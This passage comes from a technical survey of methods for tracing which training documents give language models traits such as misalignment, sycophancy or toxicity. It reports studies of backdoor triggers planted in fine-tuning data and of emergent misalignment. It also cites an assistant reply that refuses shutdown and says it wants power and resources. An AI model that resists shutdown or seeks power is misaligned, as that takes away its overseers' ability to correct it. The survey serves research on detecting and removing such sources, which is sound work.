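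Describing a disposition by contrast can remove much of this unwanted content. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this on grammar, where training a second model without certain sentences could show whether they had taught the first model a rule. It first ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself". It then compared this with a ranking that subtracted their influence on an incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself", which leaves little except the grammar. The two rankings were similar for some constructions, such as the word order of questions, but for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the sentences that taught the rule.

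A flattering reply has no such twin, because making it honest changes many words at once. Researchers need other ways to build the contrast.

### Averaging over many replies

The simplest remedy is to average the gradients of many replies that show the trait. Suppose each gradient has a trait part of size 1, a part of size 5 that all the replies share (English, the tone of an assistant) and a part of size 10 that is specific to that reply. If the reply-specific parts are independent, averaging 100 replies shrinks that part to about 1. The shared part stays at 5, so most of the averaged query is still something other than the trait.

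In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language. Their model's own replies were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other to serve as queries, so they took toxic completions from a public benchmark and averaged their gradients. They scored a billion tokens of web text, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained a model with 160 million parameters. Removing up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut toxicity by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

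Common words and punctuation were earning high scores, so the team subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions:

$$q=\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{non-toxic}}.$$

In the example above, the subtraction removes the shared part of size 5 if both sets of replies contain it. If the toxic completions come from forum posts and the others from news articles, the query will also contain the difference between forum posts and news articles. The full method then scores individual tokens and trains the model to avoid the worst ones. It reduces toxicity far more than removal did, but that result does not show how much the subtraction contributed.

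The wording of the replies also matters. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Their query was the average log-likelihood of suitable replies to 300 such questions. One of these replies begins "I cannot provide", as does the response in a top-ranked training example that they show. Training on an example can raise this average by teaching the model the phrase or by teaching it when to abstain. In retraining, deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, though errors elsewhere in the method could also explain this.

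Summing the loss over tokens also skews the average towards long replies, just as it favours long training documents. Luo and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that short responses had the largest gradients when the loss was averaged per token.

### Weighting replies by a judge's scores

Paulo and colleagues build the contrast from several answers that the fine-tuned model gives to the same question, weighting each by how far its judge score lies from that question's average. If $s_{qi}$ is the score of answer $y_{qi}$ to question $x_q$, from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), the query is

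$$f(\theta)=\sum_q\sum_i (s_{qi}-\bar s_q)\,\log p_\theta(y_{qi}\mid x_q),$$

with the weights held fixed while computing the gradient.

Take three answers to the question about a pan of burning oil. One says to cover the pan and turn off the heat, and scores 9. A vaguer one scores 6, and one that recommends throwing water on the fire scores 0. The mean is 5, so the weights are $+4$, $+1$ and $-5$. If all three gradients contain the same component $c$, for English or for the subject of kitchen fires, its total contribution is

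$$4c+1c-5c=0.$$

The advice to use water appears only in the third answer and keeps its full weight of $-5$.

The cancellation is exact only for features that are equally strong in every answer. If the dangerous answer is also the only one with exclamation marks, the exclamation marks also get a weight of $-5$. Such accidents have to average out over other questions, which they won't if the judge systematically favors some style, such as cautious disclaimers.

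This query also has a firmer justification than an average over hand-picked replies. The judge's score for a piece of text has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, but the average score does, by an identity that is standard in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(s(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

Any constant $b$ gives the same result, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Subtracting the question's mean makes the estimate less noisy and changes only its scale. With enough samples, the query points in the direction that raises the average judge score fastest. Researchers also use this score to measure the trait, so the query matches the evaluation.

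The identity holds only for answers the model produces, and the prompts must come from the setting where the trait appears. The model's answers to a question must also differ in score, because if all ten get the same score, every weight is zero and the question adds nothing. The judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers from before fine-tuning as aligned, so they would have offered little contrast.

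The choice of questions made little difference. Paulo and colleagues built queries from 22, 36 or all 44 of their questions, and training on successive tenths of each ranking gave very similar results whichever query they used. A query built only from questions about safety also predicted misalignment on questions about the model's worldview, and vice versa, though predictions were slightly better when the categories matched. This suggests that the query captures something more general than the subjects of the questions.

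### Keeping track of the sign

A ranking is easy to read upside down. In the previous section's influence formula, which starts with a minus sign, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises $f$. In the burning-oil example, raising $f$ makes the model better aligned, so the examples that misalign it most have the most negative scores. Flipping the signs of the weights in $f$, to $-4$, $-1$ and $+5$, puts those examples at the top.

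Some papers use the loss on a reply as the query, and this loss falls as the reply's log-probability rises. Sindlinger and colleagues do this and also leave out the minus sign, so the two changes cancel and a positive score still marks an example that supports the reply. The words "helpful" and "harmful" can also mislead. Luo and colleagues call an example helpful if it should strengthen the target behaviour, so in a study of sycophancy, a "helpful" example would make the model more sycophantic.

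### Replacing the reply with a concept

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, builds its query from a vector $v$ that represents the trait at some layer of the model. This vector can be an SAE feature or a probe, a direction in the activations that tracks a concept.

A common way to get a probe is to take the difference between two averages:

$$v=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\lVert\mu^+-\mu^-\rVert},$$

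where $\mu^+$ is the average activation on texts that show the concept and $\mu^-$ the average on texts that don't. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge? (2026)*, for example, uses 5,000 texts of each kind and reads the activations at the last token. Anything common to both groups drops out, as it did in the toxicity query. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call such directions persona vectors when they stand for character traits, and Kowal and colleagues use their vectors for "evil" and sycophancy.

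The new query is the strength of the concept on a text $x$,

$$f_v(x;\theta)=v\cdot a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Putting this into the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A high score means that training more on $z$ would make the concept more active when the model processes $x$, so the method still needs a text to use as $x$. The team samples answers from the fine-tuned model and uses either the one that shows the trait most strongly or the top five, and the choice between them made little difference.

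The choice of layer limits what the method can detect. Parameters above layer $\ell$ have no effect on $a_\ell$, so their part of the query gradient is zero. Concept Influence therefore cannot attribute a disposition to an example that changes only how the upper layers turn the concept into words.

### Projection difference and vector filter

Concept Influence requires a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive two scores from it, by successive approximations, that take much less compute. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations on $x$ with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x)=J_x^\top v$. For the relevant parameters, those up to layer $\ell$, the training gradient is likewise $J_z^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient with respect to the activations.

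1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as TracIn does. The score becomes $-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$. This ignores the resistance of the other training examples.

2. Replace $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix, leaving $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. The product describes how a change learned on the training example carries over to $x$. Dropping it assumes that the change carries over unaltered, however different the two texts are, and $x$ disappears from the formula.

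3. Replace the gradient with a difference between activations. If the example has prompt $u$ and response $y$, and the model would have answered $y'$, training should move its activations roughly from those for $y'$ towards those for $y$. This gives the projection difference, $v^\top[a(u,y)-a(u,y')]$, which Chen and colleagues had proposed for screening fine-tuning data.

4. Drop the model's own answer. The result is the vector filter, $v^\top a(u,y)$, which measures how strongly the concept appears in the training example.

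The third step is a plausible substitution, not a derivation, because the direction that reduces the loss fastest need not point from one answer's activations to the other's. The fourth step can change the ranking a great deal. Suppose one training response has a sycophancy projection of 5, and the model's own answer would also have had 5. Another response has a projection of 3, and the model's own answer would have had 0. The projection differences are 0 and 3, but the vector filter ranks the first response higher, even though training on it would do little to make the model more sycophantic.

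For 1,000 training examples, the team measured the following times, which leave out the cost of fitting the Hessian:

| Method | What stands for the trait | Work for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Loss on the most trait-like answers | A gradient, compared using the inverse Hessian | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Strength of the vector on those answers | The same | 1,170 s |
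| Projection difference | The vector | Generate an answer and read two activations | 142 s |
| Vector filter | The vector | Read one activation | 57 s |

Both methods that need less compute can also run on the original model, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it. This screening is useful only if the vector continues to represent the same trait during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* offers some evidence that it does, since persona vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant towards the same trait.

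### How well Concept Influence works

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through the data, ranked the examples, removed the top or bottom of the ranking and retrained. An LLM judge then scored the new model from 0 to 100 for evil or for sycophancy.

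Concept Influence changed Qwen's evil score more effectively than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure code produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset selected by the ranking produced about 10. Kowal and colleagues report more generally that training on the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset did, and they conclude that a small share of the examples can dominate the effect.

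The low-compute methods worked well where the training data resembled the trait, as with the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. One would expect this from the second approximation, because a wrong sum shows little sign of evil. Its effect on the trait depends on how learning carries over from maths to other subjects, which neither method takes into account.

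The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. On Qwen, the projection difference worked best for the opinions and the medical advice. The team suggests that subtracting the model's own answer helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, vector-based methods did better than influence functions for both traits, although the insecure code caused no misalignment in that model, so there was no misalignment to trace.

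These experiments don't show how much of the advantage comes from using a concept. The influence functions in the comparison used the loss on one or five highly evil answers, with no contrasting answers to cancel out the effects of subject and wording. A judge-weighted query would have been a stronger baseline. The half-benign datasets also make the task easier, because a method can do well just by separating good examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues ran a harder test in which all the ranked examples were bad. Removing the top fifth of their ranking still reduced misalignment more than removing a random fifth.

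Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers wrote and of which 2–3% is toxic. They used the base version of an older model, Qwen2-7B, because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well. Training on all the data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained the base model on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, it again scored 67 on conversation, with an evil score of 0.8.

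The simplest method therefore gave the best result. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the team kept very little data, though the difference was within the error bars, and better when the team kept more than 10%. All of these evil scores are within two points of each other on a 100-point scale. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. The result is useful for choosing training data but is weaker evidence that the method found the sources of a trait.

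### Comparing representation gradients

Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to activations in another way. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), compares a training example directly with one undesirable reply and needs no concept vector. It summarizes each of the two by a signature,

$$h(z)=\big[\,a_{\text{last}}(z),\;g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\big].$$

The first half of each signature is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which reflects what the model has been asked. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which shows how the model would have to change to produce that response. Both halves come from the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or from the last layer if no single layer stands out. The score is the cosine similarity between the two signatures.

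The team mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. When RepT traced a harmful reply back to the training data, at least 98% of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 43–56% for the best gradient-based method. In another test, a trigger word in the prompt changed the sentiment of the model's replies. RepT again found the planted examples almost perfectly, while the gradient-based methods did little better than chance. On a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary influence function.

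Both tests favour a method that uses the prompt. The harmful examples contain harmful requests, as do the test prompts, and the trigger word appears in both the planted examples and the test prompts. Matching activations could therefore find these examples even if their responses had no effect. With emergent misalignment, the training prompts may be requests for code while the test prompts are questions about ruling the world, so the first half of the signature could easily point to the wrong examples.

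### Asking a judge to score the documents

The most direct method is to describe the trait in words and have a language model score every document against the description. This works on any text, requires neither gradients nor access to the trained model's weights, and gives a score that people can understand.

Paulo and colleagues tried their rubric for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, but the probabilities behind its labels could still be used to rank the advice.

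A judge scores a document's content, which can differ from the document's effect on a model. The team showed this on a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. Given a random good example and a random bad one, WildGuard ranked the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores computed with EK-FAC. Yet removing the top fifth of examples by influence lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the top fifth by WildGuard's scores. RepT's near-perfect precision has the same limitation, because Li and colleagues checked whether it found the planted examples but did not measure which of them had the most effect.

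A judge is also limited by its instructions. If the rubric measures hostility towards humans, insecure code will score low, even though training on it can make a model hostile. The judge's scores are also the same for every model, but Paulo and colleagues found that the examples that matter most differ between model families.

### Choosing the concept in advance

Probes and rubrics both require the researcher to name the trait before looking for its source. This makes the claim clear, but the researcher's idea of the trait may differ from what the model has learned. Suppose a model fine-tuned on bad career advice has become careless rather than malicious. A vector built from cruel and kind answers might give its training data low scores, because bad career advice is rarely cruel. If the judge evaluating the model also looks for cruelty, the researcher will miss both the carelessness and the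 data that caused it.

The same method can also produce vectors that have different effects in different models. Coalson and colleagues computed a toxicity direction from 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. In an ordinary model, adding more of this direction to the activations steadily made the output more toxic. In a model they had trained to avoid toxic tokens, adding it had no effect, while subtracting it made the model toxic on every prompt. They conclude that the direction in the second model suppresses toxicity. Because a probe can separate toxic from non-toxic text in both models, researchers have to steer the model with a vector to find out what the vector does.

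*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist (2026)* found that the standard procedure gave no usable vector for some traits, but that a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned version of the model could recover the direction. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the trait.

Activations also reflect wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models (2026)* tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence that shares its words but means something else. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models sometimes represented it as closer to the sentence with shared words. If most of the texts used to compute a sycophancy vector contain "great question", the vector may partly track that phrase.

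Researchers can rely less on a concept chosen in advance by letting the data or the model suggest one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which SAE features differ between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset. They treat the resulting list as hypotheses about what a model might learn from the data. Using this approach on the preference data for Olmo 3, they found that training on it made the model easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of its safeguards.

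Other methods look for what training changed inside the model, for instance by taking the difference between activations before and after. Kowal and colleagues did a small experiment of this kind with a 33-million-parameter story model that they had trained to produce hostile text after a trigger. They took the features that had newly appeared during this training and used them as queries for Concept Influence. The queries used no information about the trigger or the hostile text, but the best set of features ranked the planted examples with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The planted behaviour was the main thing that training had added to this model, whereas ordinary post-training changes many things at once, so someone would still have to decide which of the new features belong to the trait.

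## Whether top-ranked documents share wording or meaning with the behaviour

Researchers score documents against a query, then read the ranked list. The top documents may be close to the behaviour in meaning or may only repeat some of its words. Grosse and colleagues found both kinds, depending on the size of the model, and their work is the source of the claim that influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

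### Abstraction and model size

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For the reply in which the assistant refuses to be shut down, the smallest model's top 20 training sequences all shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise almost unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. The largest model's top sequence came from a story in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, and its second was about a man dying of thirst in the desert who faces a snake.

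Other queries followed the same pattern. When a user proposed a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, the assistant warned of "a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top sequence was a comment about parody that contained this phrase, while the largest model's was a passage on designing objectives for AI agents. In another reply, the assistant jokingly described Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. All of the smallest model's top 50 sequences contained words from the reply, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 were political satire, fake news and parodies. The difference between the models was smaller for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

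In three of the replies, an early assistant talked like a misaligned AI. It refused to be shut down in the first, planned to make as many paperclips as possible in the second, and said it wanted power and resources in the third. For the largest model, the top-ranked sequences for the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction about humanlike AIs, and those for the other two were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the replies. They conclude that the model was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at an abstract level. They see this as weak evidence against the alternative that it was planning towards a goal, because a model could learn to plan from so many examples that none of them would rank highly.

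The main results come from scans of at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. A few examples come from a keyword-filtered set, but keyword filtering favours sequences that share words with the behaviour, so it can't be the reason the largest model's top-ranked sequences shared so few.

How the team chose and read the examples matters more. The paper lists 29 queries, and for several of them it shows the second, third or fourth sequence in the ranking instead of the first. The team also left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, which are the ones most likely to match on wording alone. The full top ten for the shutdown reply in the largest model is more mixed than the two best-known examples. Four of the ten feature talking machines, including a home assistant that locks its owner in. The others include a truck sale that went wrong, a conversation between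 geometric shapes, and a political commentary containing the words "dependence on the continuation of". In its reply, the assistant had said that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment".

Crowdworkers read the top six sequences for each of seven queries at three model sizes. The queries did not include the shutdown reply. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but they had been told that connections might be subtle, and they saw no random sequences for comparison. One worker suggested that JavaScript code had influenced a wage calculation because both contained dollar signs. Even for the largest model, one of the top sequences for a question about the first US president was about *Doctor Who*, and the worker could connect the two only through the word "first".

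The team's translation experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of relevance. They took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown reply, translated the query and reply into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the sequences' influence. They did the same for a sentence about what water is made of. In the smallest model, the English text had almost no influence on the translations, but its influence grew with model size, which shared words can't account for.

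All of these scores are for pretrained models smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that gave the replies. They are evidence about how the model became able to produce such a reply, not about why the assistant chose it. Because the rankings change so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant.

### Why shared words raise a score

The structure of the gradient explains much of this. As in K-FAC, each token's gradient for a layer is the product of an output gradient $s$ and an input $a$. For a query token with gradient $s\,a^\top$ and a document token with $s'a'^\top$, the dot product is

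$$\langle s\,a^\top,\;s'a'^\top\rangle=(s\cdot s')(a\cdot a').$$

EK-FAC rescales the directions in these products, and the score adds up the results over all pairs of tokens and all layers.

A pair of tokens therefore contributes a lot only if the layer receives similar inputs in both places and training would change its output in similar ways. A repeated phrase meets both conditions. If, for example, an exact repetition scores 1 on each factor and a passage on the same theme scores 0.3, the themed passage contributes only 0.09, because the two factors are multiplied. If a larger model represents the two passages more similarly, so that each factor rises to 0.7, the contribution becomes 0.49. This is one way influence could become more abstract as models get larger.

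It also suggests that the layers should differ. Near the bottom of the network, the inputs are close to the words, and near the top, the output gradients depend heavily on which word comes next. Grosse and colleagues rescored the top 10,000 sequences using only a third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers at a time. For the reply about wanting power, the top result using the upper third was a business text about "learning organizations", apparently because it contained "survive and thrive". The top result using the middle third was a passage on why a machine with a goal would disable its own off switch. Whether the top result matches in wording or in meaning can therefore depend on which layers the researchers include, even with the same model, query and formula.

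Word order also affects influence scores. The team wrote artificial training sentences about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence on the query as long as it kept its meaning and the name came last. Changing the meaning lowered the influence, and so did putting the name first. A sentence with the name first had no more influence than one containing the name without the fact. The query requires the model to predict the name from the office, and putting the name first reverses that task. The scores in this test therefore tracked meaning only when the name came last. The team adds that real training might carry the fact over to the other order in ways that influence functions miss.

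### Three explanations of shared wording

When the top documents mostly share words with a behaviour, the cause could be the estimator, the query or the model. The estimator might score documents with shared strings higher than their effect in training justifies. If the query uses the log-probability of an exact reply, it might measure the reply's wording rather than the behaviour, and even an accurate ranking would then show only which documents influenced that wording. Or the model might have learned the behaviour from surface cues, in which case documents containing those cues are its source.

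Top-ranked documents may share words with the behaviour because of the estimator, the query, or surface cues the model learned from, and more than one of these explanations can hold at once. Researchers can test the estimator by scoring the same documents for the same model and query with a different method. They can test the query by paraphrasing or translating the reply, subtracting a contrasting one, or replacing it with a concept vector. They need to retrain the model to test whether it learned from surface cues. If removing the documents with the most shared words changes the behaviour more than removing the same number of other documents, the shared words were not just an artefact.

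There is some evidence that the shared wording is not simply the result of a crude estimator. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with a plain dot product of gradients in the 810-million-parameter model. The top sequences from EK-FAC, the more accurate of the two, clearly shared tokens with the queries, while those from the dot product had no noticeable connection to them. The team also tested six famous quotations, where copying is the obvious explanation and a sound estimator should therefore find shared wording. The top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same passage.

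### Keyword search on facts

Studies of fact tracing have often compared influence methods with keyword search. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search retrieved more of the sentences that stated a fact, but the examples TrackStar chose raised the probability of the right answer more. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two other results. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it, and keyword search found the relevant examples better than TracIn or a comparison of embeddings did. In the other, Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and it placed documents supporting a fact in its top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

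If anything, these results suggest that influence methods don't just match keywords. A sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France has to name Paris and France, so a test that counts such sentences favours word matching. A method that only matched words would have done as well as keyword search, but the influence methods did worse. They were finding something else, and the comparison can't show whether that was a real cause or noise.

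### Whether influential examples carry the property

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their study to settle this by controlling the training data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it. They trained one model on all the sentences and a second on only those without the property. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, since it had evidently learned those from the sentences with the property. They then checked whether the influence methods ranked those sentences near the top.

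The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The team studied four grammatical constructions and a set of facts, and tested K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain comparison of gradient directions. Filtering mostly worked for grammar. On pairs testing words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, accuracy was 86% for the full model and 54% for the filtered one. Filtering worked poorly for facts. The model trained on Wikipedia was correct on 20.5% of the facts its corpus supported, and still on 17.3% after the team removed the supporting sentences. That left 261 facts to trace.

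The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, taking the highest figure from the three methods. Sentences are ranked by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and their influence on the incorrect one.

| Property | Influence methods, at most | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order of questions | 51% | About the same |
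| "Anymore" and similar words | 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search is perfect on reflexives largely because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". Subtracting their keyword scores leaves a search for one word, and almost any sentence containing that word has the property. On facts, the same subtraction hurts keyword search. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". Keyword search did much better on facts when the team used only the correct sentence, so the table understates its performance there.

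Many of the influential sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. For words like "anymore", some of the top sentences contained only the negation or only a word of this type. Exact wording also mattered a lot. Among the top sentences that did have the property, fewer than 3% for reflexives and questions used a different form from the test sentence. For words like "anymore", about 30% did. For example, a sentence with "ever" supported one with "at all".

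For facts, the ranking seems to depend mostly on shared names. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes this to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. In this case the estimator does favour shared words. But the models also kept most of their facts after losing the sentences that supported them, so some of those facts may have come from sentences that mention only one name.

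The results come from small models with one training run per dataset. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues for the view that surface structure drives influence, which fairly describes the 810-million-parameter model but not the largest one. They did not retrain without the influential sentences that lacked the property, so they can't tell whether sentences like the one about the boy's knee had any effect.

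### Removing indirect evidence of a grammatical rule

Dai and colleagues ran that kind of test a month earlier. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. Each query combined 307 to 462 pairs of a correct sentence $x^+$ and an incorrect one $x^-$, using the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This gives more weight to pairs where the model's preference for the correct sentence is weak or wrong. They ranked all the training sentences, used hand-written rules to set aside those that contained the phenomenon, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They call these sentences indirect evidence.

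One test pair consists of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself". One piece of indirect evidence for this pair was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Its reflexive pronoun agrees with the subject, but it lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence hard.

The team then retrained the models from scratch without these sentences and tested them on new pairs. For comparison, they removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 that keyword search rated most similar to the query pairs. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the random removal did for every phenomenon and all five initializations, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the keyword matches did. Removing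 a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the query pairs than random sentences did, with keyword scores 15–33% higher. They shared much more grammatical structure. For 11 phenomena, the team could count how many of the structural conditions in its rules each sentence met, and the influential sentences met them at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

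The ranking beat a keyword search at finding sentences that mattered in training, which is good evidence that influence functions don't only pick up shared words. This is surprising for such small models, because the top-ranked sequences for Grosse and colleagues' 810-million-parameter model matched on short strings. The difference may be partly due to the query, since hundreds of contrasting pairs cancel out most of the vocabulary, whereas a single long reply keeps all of it. The two studies also looked at different parts of the ranking. Grosse and colleagues read the top 20 sequences, while Dai and colleagues averaged over 60,000, and the first few dozen of those could still be close matches in wording.

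The largest drops in accuracy mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time. Dai and colleagues note that in such cases, removing sentences may only change how the model responds to the templates used to build the test pairs. They also did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed.

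### When the model responds to surface cues

Documents that share the behaviour's form are sometimes correctly ranked at the top, because the model did learn from that form. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a coding dataset happens to use unusually formal prompts, a model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

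They found a range of such failures in commercial models of the time. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the right answer was 13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. GPT-5.1 turned a short list of suggestions for different kinds of weather into Python code, perhaps because each suggestion began with "if".

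The team found these cases with an automated search. A language model writes prompts that combine a few features, such as technical content or a demand for a one-word answer. A judge scores the replies for a given failure, and the next round favours the features that produced high scores. Each search returned 75 prompts. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, Opus 4.5 on 9%, and Tülu 3, an open model, on 85%. Because the search selected prompts for failure, these rates don't show how often ordinary users would see it.

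Murray and colleagues also reworded the most successful prompts, making 20 versions of each without changing their substance. The failures were only slightly less common, and for most behaviours they still occurred in tens of percent of replies. The trigger was therefore more likely to be the format, tone or type of question than an exact string. Such cues have little to do with what the user wants, but a keyword search could still miss them. The team then searched Tülu 3's public fine-tuning data for the sources of the failures, and they report that many have simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation or a narrow set of examples representing a broad concept.

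A ranking can be correct even when its top documents seem unrelated to the trait. If a model contradicts its users because a fine-tuning dataset paired short true-or-false questions with corrections, those questions should rank near the top. A reader expecting texts about arrogance might mistake this result for an error.

### From grammar and facts to traits

Grammar and facts make good tests because researchers know which sentences ought to matter and can build a matching incorrect sentence. Neither is true of traits, but some of the findings probably carry over. Sindlinger and colleagues needed the contrast most where a single word decided whether a sentence was correct. Using the log-probability of a flattering reply alone probably has the same weakness, and documents that share its stock phrases could rank highest, as documents that shared names did for facts. The grammar results also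 suggest that many of the documents behind a trait will not display it, so the number of top documents that contain flattery would be a poor measure of success.

Model size is harder to allow for. The controlled tests used models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, while the evidence for abstract influence comes mainly from a 52-billion-parameter model. No one checked the larger model's rankings by retraining it, because that would have been too expensive. If influence becomes more abstract with size, extrapolating from small models will overstate the role of wording in larger ones.

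A similar theme does not prove influence either. Fine-tuning on villain-themed web documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on insecure code did, even though the code shares no words or obvious theme with the harmful answers.

The experimental design that Dai and colleagues used would also work for traits at the scale of fine-tuning. A team could retrain a model three times, first without the examples that an influence method ranks highest, then without the same number of examples that share the most words with replies showing the trait, and finally without a random set. If the first removal weakened the trait clearly more than the second, the influence method would have found relevant examples that a keyword search could not.

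## Checking attribution scores by retraining

A high attribution score for a training example is a prediction that the model would show the trait less if it had trained without that example. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the training data and retraining the model. They can change the data in several ways, and a ranking that passes one test can fail another.

### Removing, keeping and binning examples

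Retraining without the highest-scoring examples tests whether the trait depends on them. If the trait weakens more than it does after a random removal of the same size, some of those examples contribute to it. A null result is harder to interpret, because the remaining examples may teach the same trait.

Removing the lowest-scoring examples tests the other end of the ranking. The trait should get stronger, because these examples contributed least to it or worked against it.

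Retraining on only the top-scoring examples tests whether they are enough to produce the trait. A smaller dataset means fewer training steps, so researchers sometimes repeat the examples. Examples that can produce the trait alone may still have had little effect on the original model if the rest of the data was already producing the trait.

These tests provide little evidence about the middle of the ranking. The scores could pass them by identifying only the few examples that most strengthen or weaken the trait, even if the order of the rest was meaningless. To check for this, researchers can sort the examples by score, split them into ten equal bins and train a separate model on each. If the scores are informative throughout the ranking, the trait should weaken steadily from the highest-scoring bin to the lowest.

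All these designs need several runs per condition. For the misalignment rates in the bad-advice study, averaging twelve models cuts the sampling error from about 2.4 percentage points to about 0.7 and evens out the effects of initialization and data order. Researchers also need a simple text classifier as a second baseline, alongside random removal. If the classifier can pick out the same examples from the text alone, computing gradients has added no benefit.

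### Bad advice in Olmo 3 7B

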